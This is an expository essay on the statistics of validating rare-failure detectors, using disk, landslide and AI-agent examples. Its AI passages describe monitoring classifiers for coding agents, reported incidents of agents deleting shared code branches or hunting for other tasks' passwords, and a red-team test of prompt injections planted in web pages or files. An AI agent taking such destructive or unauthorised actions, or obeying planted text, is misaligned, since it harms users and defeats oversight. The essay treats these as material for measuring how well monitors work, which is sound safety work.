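# Validating classifiers for rare failures when data are imbalanced and clustered

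## What it takes to test a detector of rare failures

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, usually after learning from examples whose class is known. A detector is a classifier that flags failures. Geologists use detectors to find slopes likely to slide, and data-centre operators use them to find disks about to fail. AI companies use them to find harmful actions by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running commands on a computer. Validating a detector means estimating how well it will do on new cases.

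The data are imbalanced because failures (the positives) make up a tiny share of all cases. Failures also tend to come in related groups, so the data are clustered, and a hundred failures may carry no more information than a few dozen unrelated ones.

Failures can be extremely rare. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes disk records called *Drive Stats*, with one row per drive per day. In the first quarter of 2026 it had 341,263 drives and logged 30,203,180 rows and 1,030 failures, or about one failure per 29,000 rows. Figures for AI agents are rougher. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) from its own coding agents over five months and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by its own staff. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a detector that checks the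 agent's actions before they run. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions for the test described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Adding another requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it.

### Four counts and four rates

Suppose that a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Dangerous here means the sort of thing in Anthropic's incident log, such as deleting shared branches of code after a vague request to tidy up, or searching a machine for passwords that belong to another task. A detector flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Each action then falls into one of four boxes:

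| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 hits (true positives) | 9,999 false alarms (false positives) | 10,089 |
| Let through | 10 misses (false negatives) | 989,901 correct passes (true negatives) | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. Its layout varies, which causes mistakes, so it helps to check the labels before reading off a number. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, put the predicted class in the rows, as above, while Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, put the true class there.

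Four rates come out of the table.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are failures, in the population where the detector will work. Here it is 100 in 1,000,000.
- Recall is the share of failures that the detector flags: hits divided by hits plus misses. Medicine uses the name sensitivity. One minus recall is the miss rate, or false-negative rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct passes.
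- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures: hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Its medical name is positive predictive value.

Recall depends only on failures and the false-positive rate only on harmless cases, so neither changes when failures become rarer, provided that the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Precision depends on both classes, and it falls as failures become rarer. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent payments and 99% of legitimate ones. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the payments it flags are legitimate.

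Prevalence therefore has to be estimated from data collected where the classifier will be used, and a test set is often a poor guide to it. Anthropic measured recall on its 52 dangerous actions and the false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. Pooling the two sets would give a prevalence of about one in 190, which reflects how the company collected its test cases rather than how often agents misbehave.

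As Hand and colleagues point out, a test set has a fixed number of cases in each class, so only two numbers in the table can vary independently between detectors. Recall and the false-positive rate are one such pair. Accuracy (the share of all cases the detector gets right) and Cohen's kappa (agreement with the true labels beyond what chance would give) each combine the pair into one number, and both become hard to interpret when failures are rare.

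Most detectors compute a score for each case and flag the case if the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, a detector misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. Recall is therefore of little use without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags every case has perfect recall.

### Test sets, folds and forests

A detector adapts to the cases it was trained on, so its score on them overstates how well it will do on new ones. The simplest remedy is to hold out some cases as a test set, train the detector on the rest, and compute the rates on the test set. Testers often train on two thirds of the cases. A larger training set gives a better detector but leaves fewer cases for testing, and when failures are rare, the test set soon has too few of them. Baygin and colleagues describe a dataset of 120 cases with 20 positives, from which a tester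 holds out 15%. The test set then contains about three positives, so one more miss lowers recall by 33 percentage points. The developer must also make every choice, including the threshold, without using the test cases, because adjusting the detector after seeing its test score amounts to training on the test set.

In k-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the data into k parts, or folds, commonly five or ten, trains the detector on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Every case then has one prediction from a detector that did not train on it, and the tester can combine these predictions into a single confusion matrix. Stratified folds keep the share of failures roughly equal across folds, which matters when failures are few. The k scores are not independent, however, because any two training sets share most of their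 cases. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* that this overlap makes the uncertainty of a cross-validated score hard to estimate.

Many of the experiments on rare and clustered failures use a random forest as the classifier. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, defined it as a collection of decision trees that vote. A decision tree sorts a case by a chain of simple tests, such as whether a slope is steeper than 30 degrees. Each tree trains on cases drawn at random with replacement from the training data, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. At each branching point, the tree chooses from a small random selection of features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and the majority vote is usually more accurate than a single tree. Each draw leaves out about a third of the cases, so each case can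 also be classified by a vote of only the trees that did not train on it. The error rate of these votes is called the out-of-bag error. Breiman thought it could replace a separate test set, though it has biases of its own.

### What a cluster is

In their basic form, all of these methods assign cases at random, which is sound when the cases are independent. Hornung and colleagues define a cluster as a set of observations that belong together and are therefore expected to resemble each other more than they resemble observations from other clusters. They may be similar in their features, their labels, or both.

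Neighbouring slopes, for example, share rock, soil and weather, as well as the shaking if an earthquake sets off the landslides. Their resemblance fades gradually with distance, so where one cluster ends and the next begins is partly the tester's decision.

In disk data, each drive forms a clear cluster. Backblaze's figures for early 2026 average about 88 daily rows per drive, and a drive's row usually changes little from one day to the next. Labelling can also multiply the positive rows. If a tester who wants early warnings marks the last ten days before each breakdown as positive, the 1,030 failures produce up to 10,300 positive rows, even though no more disks have failed.

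The third case is variants of one prompt (the text given to a language model). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 scenarios where text planted in a web page or file is meant to hijack the agent. The firm ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model. Repeating a scenario shows whether an attack works every time or only occasionally, but it adds little information about attacks built on a different idea, for which the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720.

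*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how clustered data can inflate a classifier's score. Four people each walk ten times, and a classifier is trained to recognise Parkinson's disease from their speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Under a random split, some of each person's walks land in the training data. The classifier learns that a speed of 0.4 belongs to a healthy person, and it scores 100% by recognising the four people rather than the disease. When the person being tested is left out of training entirely, the classifier can no longer predict the slow healthy walker or the fast patient, and accuracy drops to roughly 50%.

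A grouped split prevents this by putting each cluster entirely in either the training data or the test data. For maps, the usual version is a spatial split, which assigns whole areas in the same way. An estimate's optimism is the amount by which it overstates how well the classifier will perform in use. In the walking example, the random split's optimism is about 50 percentage points if the classifier is meant for people who aren't in the training data.

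### New cases or new clusters

That "if" matters because testers often confuse how well a detector will do on new cases from clusters in its training data with how well it will do on clusters outside that data. The same detector can do well on one kind of cluster and poorly on the other, without either result being wrong.

Saeb and colleagues say the right test depends on how the tool will be used. A tool that diagnoses new patients needs to be tested on people absent from the training data. A tool that follows one patient over time may train on that patient's earlier records and should then be tested on their later ones. The software package *NoLimits.jl* (2026) supports both options for mixed-effects models, which fit an individual adjustment for each person. When it holds out some of a person's observations, it uses the rest to estimate that person's adjustment. When it holds out all of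 them, it has no data to estimate the adjustment, so the model has to predict as it would for a new person.

Both questions arise with disks and agents. An operator has old drives with long histories and also buys new models. A company that monitors agents will see more incidents of the kinds it has already studied, and occasionally a kind that nobody has labelled. A single recall figure reflects real use only if the test mixes familiar and new cases in the same proportions as real use. Few testers can know those proportions, so it seems better to report recall separately for familiar and new cases.

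How new a test location is to a model depends on how close it is to the training data. *Influence of river incision on landslides triggered in Nepal* (2025), a study of landslides from the Gorkha earthquake, tested its models with two splits. The first split individual landslides, so training and test landslides were mixed together on the same slopes. The second divided the region into squares and held out alternate ones. This is a harder test, but each held-out square still has training squares next to it, and every landslide came from the same earthquake. Neither split can measure how well the models would do after the next earthquake or in another mountain range.

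*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues that the choice of split should depend on how far the places to be predicted lie from the training points, both on the map and in their features. Random folds reproduce those distances only where the training points are a random sample of the whole area. A spatial split there makes the map look much worse than it is. A grouped split is therefore the right choice when the detector will face new clusters, but it can be too pessimistic otherwise. Hornung and colleagues consider new clusters the much more common case, at least where clusters are as small as households.

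Repeating the test does not help if the data are split incorrectly. Baygin and colleagues note that repeated random splits can give nearly the same score each time because data from the same people appear in both the training and test sets. For any claim about new people, they count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units, whereas most software would count 600.

Even a correct grouped split can overestimate a classifier's performance. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that in a small dataset, the developer has seen the test subjects and may have tuned the algorithm's settings to suit them, even if the algorithm was never trained on their data. It proposes isolating a large test set from the start or repeating the study on new data under a preregistered plan. Trajectory Labs took a similar precaution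 when it withheld its 72 scenarios from Anthropic.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Algebra gives the most certain results, but they are also the narrowest. Given the prevalence, the recall and the false-positive rate, we can calculate the four counts and every score built on them. The 90% and the 1% in the running example are assumptions, though, and anyone testing a real detector has to measure the actual values.

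If a detector catches 45 of 50 failures, sampling theory gives the range of true recall values consistent with that result, as long as the failures are independent or the tester has some idea how strongly they are related.

In a simulation, the researcher defines the process that generates the data, so they can find the true error and directly measure how optimistic each estimate is. Saeb and colleagues did this by generating ten extra subjects that were not used in any cross-validation. But the researcher also chooses how much clusters differ, and the result may not hold for data where they differ more or less.

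Re-analyses of real data avoid that choice, but the classifier's true performance is unknown. A researcher scores the same classifier on the same data under a random split and a grouped one. The gap between the scores shows how much the first depended on familiar clusters. Which score is closer to performance in use depends on whether the detector will be applied to familiar clusters or new ones.

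Audits of detectors in use are the best way to find misses that nobody suspected, because the auditor also examines cases the detector let through. They take a lot of work when failures are rare. In the running example, the 10 misses are among 989,911 actions, and an auditor who checks 1,000 of those at random will find no miss about 99 times in 100. Monitoring records from live systems take less work to obtain and show the number of alerts, but they aren't enough on their own to calculate recall, because a miss raises no alert.

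Real failures are scarce, so tests of detectors for dangerous AI behaviour use staged ones. People or models write hundreds of attacks, enough to compare detectors and find their weak spots. But recall on staged attacks may differ from recall on the failures that agents produce unprompted, and Anthropic warns readers not to treat its miss rate on synthetic attacks as the miss rate on real traffic.

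## How accuracy, kappa and other scores change as failures become rarer

Most published tests reduce the confusion matrix to a single number. Hand and colleagues cite a review of classification studies in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates (one minus accuracy). Almost any such number depends on both the detector's recall and false-positive rate and the prevalence of failures in the population. We can separate these effects algebraically by holding the detector's recall and false-positive rate fixed, lowering the prevalence, and recalculating the score.

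Accuracy depends less on recall as failures become rarer. The detector in the running example catches 90% of dangerous actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, so it handles 989,991 of the million actions correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%. A detector that never flags anything is wrong only about the 100 dangerous actions, so its accuracy is 99.99%. Accuracy equals πr + (1 − π)(1 − f), where π is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, so recall is weighted by prevalence. With one failure in 10,000, raising recall from zero to 100% adds 0.01 percentage points to accuracy, while lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9% adds about ten times as much.

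Precision does show the false alarms. It is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so a reviewer looks at about 112 flagged actions for every dangerous one. Precision equals πr / q, where q = πr + (1 − π)f is the flag rate, the share of all cases that the detector flags. Once failures are much rarer than false alarms, nearly all flags are false alarms, so q stays nearly constant as π shrinks and precision falls almost in proportion to prevalence.

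### Kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into classes. Two people who both say "harmless" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if they never look at the cases. Kappa therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest, so that perfect agreement gives 1:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

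Chance accuracy is what the detector would achieve if it flagged the same number of cases at random. It would then correctly flag a share πq of all cases as failures and correctly pass a share (1 − π)(1 − q) as harmless. In the running example these add up to 98.98%. The detector's actual accuracy is 99.00%, an improvement of about 0.018 percentage points out of a possible 1.02, which gives a ratio of 0.017.

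Putting the formulas for accuracy and chance accuracy into the definition gives kappa in terms of the four rates:

κ = 2π(1 − π)(r − f) / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

*The Problem with Kappa* (Powers, 2012) gives an equivalent formula. The table shows how the scores of the detector from the running example change as failures become rarer, with recall fixed at 90% and the false-positive rate at 1%. It includes two other common scores: F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels when both are coded as 0 and 1.

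| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.09 |

On the scale that many researchers use to describe kappa in words, this detector's rating falls from "almost perfect" to "substantial" to "slight" as failures become rarer. Kappa is still 0.89 at a prevalence of 10%, and most of the fall comes after failures have become about as rare as false alarms. When π is far below f, kappa is roughly 2π(r − f) / f, so failures that are ten times rarer give a kappa about ten times lower.

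The table also shows that kappa and F1 converge. With rare failures and few flags, kappa is close to F1 multiplied by (r − f) / r, which is 0.99 here. Although F1 makes no correction for chance, the two scores are nearly equal in this range, so reporting both adds little information.

Kappa still has an advantage over accuracy, because it is zero whenever r equals f. This is the case for a detector that never flags, one that flags everything, and one that flags at random. A reader who sees a kappa of zero next to an accuracy of 99.99% can therefore tell that something is wrong.

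### Kappa's paradoxes

Medical researchers noticed kappa's odd behaviour in studies of agreement between clinicians. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) traces the discussion to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti titled "High agreement but low kappa". In 1993, Byrt and colleagues separated two causes of this behaviour, prevalence and bias.

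The table shows the prevalence paradox. When one class is very common, chance accuracy is high, so kappa is low even when agreement is excellent. From the first row to the last, accuracy rises from 94.5% to 99.0% while kappa drops from 0.89 to 0.017.

The bias paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters use the classes at different rates than when they use them at the same rate, even if the number of disagreements is the same. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are failures and two detectors each make 100 errors. The first catches 50 failures and raises 50 false alarms, so it flags 100 cases, which matches the number of failures, and its kappa is 0.44. The second catches all 100 failures and raises 100 false alarms, so it flags 200 cases, and its kappa is 0.62. This looks perverse when kappa measures agreement between two doctors, because a pair that disagrees about how common a disease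 is can score higher than a pair that agrees. It is less of a problem for failure detectors, because most operators would prefer the one that misses no failures.

Byrt and colleagues proposed an adjusted kappa that removes both effects, to be read alongside the original. With two classes, it equals twice the accuracy minus one. It doesn't help with rare failures, because a detector that never flags anything scores 0.9998, higher than the running example's 0.98.

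Delgado and Tibau argue that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa. In one of their families of confusion matrices, hits, false alarms and correct passes stay at one each while misses increase. As misses rise from 4 to 100, the Matthews coefficient falls from −0.30 to −0.49, as it should, but kappa rises from −0.21 to −0.02. They conclude that kappa is unsafe for comparing classifiers.

The examples are correct, but they don't describe a normal comparison. In the two-class cases, kappa is below zero wherever it moves the wrong way, so the classifier does worse than chance. The data also change along with the classifier, with the number of positives growing from 5 to 101 as the misses grow from 4 to 100. If two detectors run on the same test set, prevalence is the same for both, and the formula above shows that the anomaly can't occur. The derivative of kappa with respect to recall has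 the same sign as π + (1 − 2π)f, and its derivative with respect to the false-positive rate has the opposite sign to π + (1 − 2π)r. Both expressions are positive whenever the test set contains both classes, so a detector with lower recall and a higher false-positive rate than its rival always has the lower kappa.

In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, Foody argues that people who use maps made from satellite images want to know how often the map is right, and that it doesn't matter to them whether some of the correct labels could have arisen by chance. Foody also notes that a map with 95% accuracy can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900, so kappa means little without the confusion matrix. The lowest value arises when, out of 1,000 points, the map has 25 misses, 25 false alarms and no hits. Such a map is worthless for finding the rare class, but in this case kappa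 is a better indicator of that than accuracy.

Powers objects that kappa was designed for two raters of equal standing, whereas a classifier is tested against labels treated as true. He prefers informedness, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. To compare the two, he constructed classifiers that output the true label in 15% of cases and guess in the rest. When 80% of the data were positive but only 20% of the guesses were, kappa was 0.08, while informedness was the correct 0.15. In the running example, informedness is 0.89 at every prevalence. It describes the detector well but is a poor guide to its usefulness, because it does not reflect that 99% of the flags are false.

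### The Matthews coefficient

Brian Matthews used his coefficient in 1975 to evaluate predictions of protein structure. In the notation above it is

MCC = (r − f) √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

Delgado and Tibau show that kappa is the harmonic mean, and the Matthews coefficient the geometric mean, of the same two numbers. For a detector that does better than chance, kappa is therefore never higher than the Matthews coefficient, and the two are equal when the detector flags exactly as many cases as there are failures. As failures become rarer than false alarms, the Matthews coefficient falls with the square root of prevalence, so a hundredfold drop in prevalence eventually divides it by about 10 and kappa by about 100.

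Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, make the main case for the Matthews coefficient. A high value guarantees that four rates are all high: recall, precision, the share of harmless cases that the detector passes, and the share of passed cases that are harmless. High informedness guarantees only three of these, and high accuracy or a high F1 guarantees only two. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, recommend the Matthews coefficient over kappa, though they note that researchers generally accept kappa as long as the class distributions are taken into account.

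A low value is harder to interpret. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman give the example of a medical test used on about 100,000 people, 101 of them sick. It detects 100 of the sick people but also flags 5,000 healthy ones. Recall is 99% and the false-positive rate is 5%, yet the coefficient is 0.136, which a reader could mistake for near-random guessing. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 1.9%, a factor of 19, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.001%. The test would work well as a first screen, followed by a more careful examination of the people it flags.

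They make three exceptions, where they consider informedness more suitable. One is judging how close a classifier is to guessing, as in the medical test. Another is comparing results from different datasets. Suppose one publication reports a classifier with 70% recall and a 30% false-positive rate on balanced data, and another reports one with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate on data with 5% positives. The second classifier is better but gets the lower Matthews coefficient, 0.3 against 0.4. If both were run on the same data, the second would have the higher coefficient, 0.6 against 0.4 on the balanced set and 0.3 against 0.2 on the other.

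The remaining exception is a test set whose prevalence differs from that in the population of interest, and much of the work on rare failures uses such test sets. For example, if Anthropic's test cases were pooled, a Matthews coefficient or kappa computed on them would change if the company had labeled 5,000 ordinary actions instead of 10,000.

The recommendation also assumes that positive and negative cases matter equally, which is rarely true of failures. Suppose a second detector for the running example flags only 10 of the 100 dangerous actions, along with 100 harmless ones. Its kappa is 0.095, over five times that of the original detector, and its Matthews coefficient is also 0.095, slightly above the original's 0.089. Both scores rank the second detector higher, even though it misses 90 dangerous actions and the original misses 10. Whether that ranking is right depends on how bad a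 miss is compared with a false alarm. The original detector catches 80 more dangerous actions but raises 9,899 more false alarms, or about 124 for each extra catch. That seems worthwhile if a false alarm means that a user clicks "allow" and a miss means a deleted database, but it may not be if an engineer has to spend an hour on each flag.

Hand and colleagues ranked four classifiers on two public datasets by ten measures, and the order changed radically from one measure to the next. They advise choosing a measure that fits the classifier's purpose, rather than using whatever is common in the field.

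### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

The scores so far describe a detector at one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. For a random ranking, the area under this curve equals the prevalence, which is 0.0001 in the running example.

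Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on prevalence, so a ROC curve stays the same as failures become rarer. People disagree about whether that is a strength.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) say they think the ROC plot misleads readers. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. One classifier reached 50% recall at a false-positive rate of 16%, which meant 500 hits and 160 false alarms on the balanced data, and 500 hits and 1,600 false alarms on the imbalanced data. Its point on the ROC curve stayed the same, but its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

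They then re-tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the program RNAmicro had the largest ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another program, MiRFinder, came second on ROC area with 0.772 and first on precision-recall area with 0.106. A researcher who can check only the top candidates in the laboratory would probably do better with MiRFinder, despite its smaller ROC area.

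Many researchers concluded that the precision-recall area is the better score for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. McDermott and colleagues consider the claim wrong and prove that the two areas differ in how they weight false positives. The ROC area is one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each failure's score in turn. The precision-recall area uses the same false-positive rates but divides each by the flag rate at its threshold before averaging, then multiplies the average by 1 − π before subtracting it from one. Flag rates are small at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the ranking count for much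 more in the precision-recall area.

For example, suppose ten cases are ranked by score and the two failures are in second and ninth place. Half of the pairs of one failure and one harmless case are in the right order, so the ROC area is 0.50. Moving either failure up one place raises it to 0.56. The precision-recall area, computed as average precision, starts at 0.36. It rises to 0.61 if the failure in second place moves to first, but only to 0.375 if the one in ninth place moves to eighth.

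McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the precision-recall area and the ROC area depends on which mistakes matter, not on imbalance. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are serious and only the highest-scoring cases will be followed up, as in choosing molecules for expensive drug trials. They recommend the ROC area when misses are serious, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and the failures still at risk of being missed have low scores.

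They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation, they repeatedly improved a model's ranking for two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. When they chose each improvement by its effect on the precision-recall area, the gains went mainly to the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets, with groups defined by sex and race, the effect was mild and appeared mostly where the groups differed more in prevalence. The proof applies to any grouping, so a team that tunes a disk-failure detector to maximise the precision-recall area could end up with one that works well for an unreliable drive model and badly for the reliable ones.

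Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance, that critics have misread it, and that the precision-recall area mixes the classifier's quality with the data's imbalance. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), the precision-recall area is usually lower than the ROC area because it measures something else, so the gap doesn't show that the ROC area exaggerates performance. The same guidance notes that neither area would change if every risk estimate from a cancer model were divided by 100, though doctors who relied on the estimates would then advise even women at very high risk against advanced surgery.

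More recent papers on rare positives criticize both the ROC area and the precision-recall area. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, says that neither area reflects the work that false positives cause. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area because false positives can far outnumber true detections even when the false-positive rate is small. It also rejects the precision-recall area, which measures the precision achievable at a given recall, because its users need the highest recall achievable within a set limit on the share of flags that are false.

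This complaint seems right for rare failures. Both areas average over thresholds that nobody would use, and the problem is worse for the ROC area, which gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. The range from 0 to 0.1% can therefore contribute at most 0.001 to the total. A detector that catches no failures until its false-positive rate reaches 0.1%, and all of them from there on, has an ROC area of 0.999. In the running example, an operator who can review at most 900 flags per million actions would catch no failures with it.

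In a less extreme case from Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation, two classifiers have the same ROC area, 0.8, but one gives some positives very high scores and the other mainly keeps positives away from very low scores. We can calculate from the simulation's score distributions that the first catches 32% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the second catches 4%. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the first catches 10% and the second 0.04%.

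This also limits McDermott and colleagues' advice to use the ROC area when misses are serious. The advice relies on a low threshold, and with one failure in 10,000 the operator may be unable to use one, however serious a miss is. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, recommend reporting the Matthews coefficient as standard instead. It refers to a definite threshold, but the score then depends on the test set's prevalence again. It is simpler to report recall at the false-positive rate the operator can tolerate.

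ROC areas also become erratic when positives are few. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. The ROC area averaged 0.5 at every ratio, but at the most extreme ratios the typical upward deviation reached about 0.25, so random guesses could score 0.75 by luck.

### Converting precision to the prevalence in use

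A test set enriched with failures is a sensible way to measure recall, and it does no harm to the false-positive rate either. Only the scores that depend on prevalence need converting. For precision, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman give the formula, which in the notation used here is

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

with r and f from the test set and π from the population where the detector will work. Suppose the test set has 1,000 dangerous actions and 1,000 harmless ones, and the detector flags 900 and 10 of them. Precision on the test set is 900 out of 910, or 98.9%. With π = 0.0001 the formula gives 0.9%.

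The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds that a flag is a real failure equal the odds of failure in the population multiplied by r / f. Here r / f is 90 and the odds of failure are 1 to 9,999, so the odds for a flag are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. For half the flags to be real, r / f has to be about 10,000, so a detector with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate of 0.009%. It would then raise about 90 false alarms in a million actions instead of 9,999.

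If a publication gives only the precision and the make-up of its test set, a reader can still calculate the precision in use. The odds that a flagged case is a failure in use equal those odds in the test set, divided by the overall odds of failure in the test set and multiplied by the overall odds of failure in use. In the example, 90 to 1 divided by 1 to 1 and multiplied by 1 to 9,999 gives the same answer as before.

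The conversion assumes that the cases within each class are typical of those in use. Testers often break this assumption on purpose. If they fill the harmless half of the test set with borderline cases, the measured false-positive rate will be higher than in ordinary traffic, and the converted precision will be too low. If the failures in the test set are crude and easy to spot, recall and converted precision will both be too high.

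Prevalence is usually the least certain of the three inputs. If between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 actions are dangerous, the same detector's precision lies between 0.09% and 8.3%. Reporting the whole range is better than picking a value in the middle, and some AI benchmarks report precision at several assumed prevalences.

### Errors in the reference labels

Everything so far assumes the labels are correct, but people assign them and sometimes make mistakes. Even an error rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most labelling work, is ten times the prevalence in the running example.

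Suppose labellers review all million actions and mislabel each one with probability 0.1%, independently of everything else. They label about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions as dangerous, and almost certainly label all or nearly all of the 100 dangerous ones correctly. About 1,100 actions are then labelled dangerous, of which only 9% really are, and prevalence appears to be 0.11% instead of 0.01%.

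A perfect detector tested against these labels flags the 100 dangerous actions and none of the 1,000 mislabelled ones, so its measured recall is about 9%. The detector from the running example catches 90 of the 100 dangerous actions and accidentally flags 1% of the mislabelled ones, which adds 10, so its measured recall is also about 9%. Measured recall is therefore the same for a detector with 100% true recall and one with 90%, and both appear to miss about nine failures in ten.

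The general formula, with e for the error rate of the labels, is

measured recall = [π(1 − e)r + (1 − π)ef] / [π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e]

Measured recall is close to the true recall when e is much smaller than π, but approaches f when e is much larger, because almost every case labelled a failure is then harmless. For a perfect detector's measured recall to fall by no more than about nine percentage points, labellers must mislabel at most about one harmless action in 100,000.

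This kind of damage takes little work to repair, because nearly all the wrong labels that matter are in the small class. Rechecking the 1,100 labelled failures more carefully would remove most of them, and the other 998,900 actions would not need re-reading. Enriched test sets are much less affected, because with 1,000 cases in each class, an error rate of 0.1% produces about one wrong label per class.

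In practice, labelling errors are seldom independent of the detector's errors, and the bias can then go in the opposite direction. The labeller and the detector may both miss a dangerous command that looks routine. If both miss the same 10 of the 100 dangerous actions and the labels are otherwise correct, the test counts 90 failures and 90 hits, so measured recall is 100% when true recall is 90%. Re-checking the labelled failures would not reveal this, because the missing 10 are among the actions that both the labeller and the detector treated as safe.

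## How few independent failures limit what a test can show

Recall is the share of failures that the classifier catches, so how precisely a test can estimate it depends on how many failures the test contains. With 50 failures, recall is equally uncertain whether the test also has 10,000 harmless cases or a million. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) gives the general rule that the sample size for recall is the number of positives, and the sample size for precision is the number of flagged cases.

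Suppose the detector from the running example catches 45 of 50 failures and flags 100 of 10,000 harmless cases. Its false-positive rate then lies between about 0.8% and 1.2%, but its recall could be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, a tester would have to label about 500,000 random cases to find 50 failures.

### Intervals for a recall estimate

Those ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A method for calculating them should produce an interval that contains the true value in 95% of repeated tests on fresh samples. The actual percentage is the method's coverage.

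The textbook method, known as the Wald interval or normal approximation, takes the observed recall r̂ from n failures and calculates

r̂ ± 1.96 √[r̂(1 − r̂)/n]

The Wald confidence interval assumes that observed recall varies around the true value in a symmetrical bell curve, and it estimates the curve's width from the observed recall. Both steps are unreliable when failures are few and recall is high. Suppose that true recall is 95% and the test has 10 failures. The detector catches all 10 about 60% of the time. The estimated width is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and excludes the true value. The interval can therefore contain the true value at most about 40% of the time. In simulations, Anglin found that it did so 40% of the time with 10 failures and 66% with 20.

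Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this erratic coverage is much more persistent than statisticians had realized and that the textbook rules for when the method is safe can't be trusted. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 cases, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time.

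Wilson's method, from 1927, considers each possible value of the true recall in turn. It uses that value, rather than the observed recall, to work out how much results would vary, and keeps the value if the observed recall lies within 1.96 standard deviations of it. The values it keeps form the interval

[r̂ + z²/2n ± z √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The centre of this interval is where recall would be if the test had about four extra failures, two caught and two missed.

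Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of hits in n independent tries. The lower end is the recall at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. For 9 hits out of 10, the lower end is 55.5%. The upper end is the recall at which a result at least as bad would occur 2.5% of the time.

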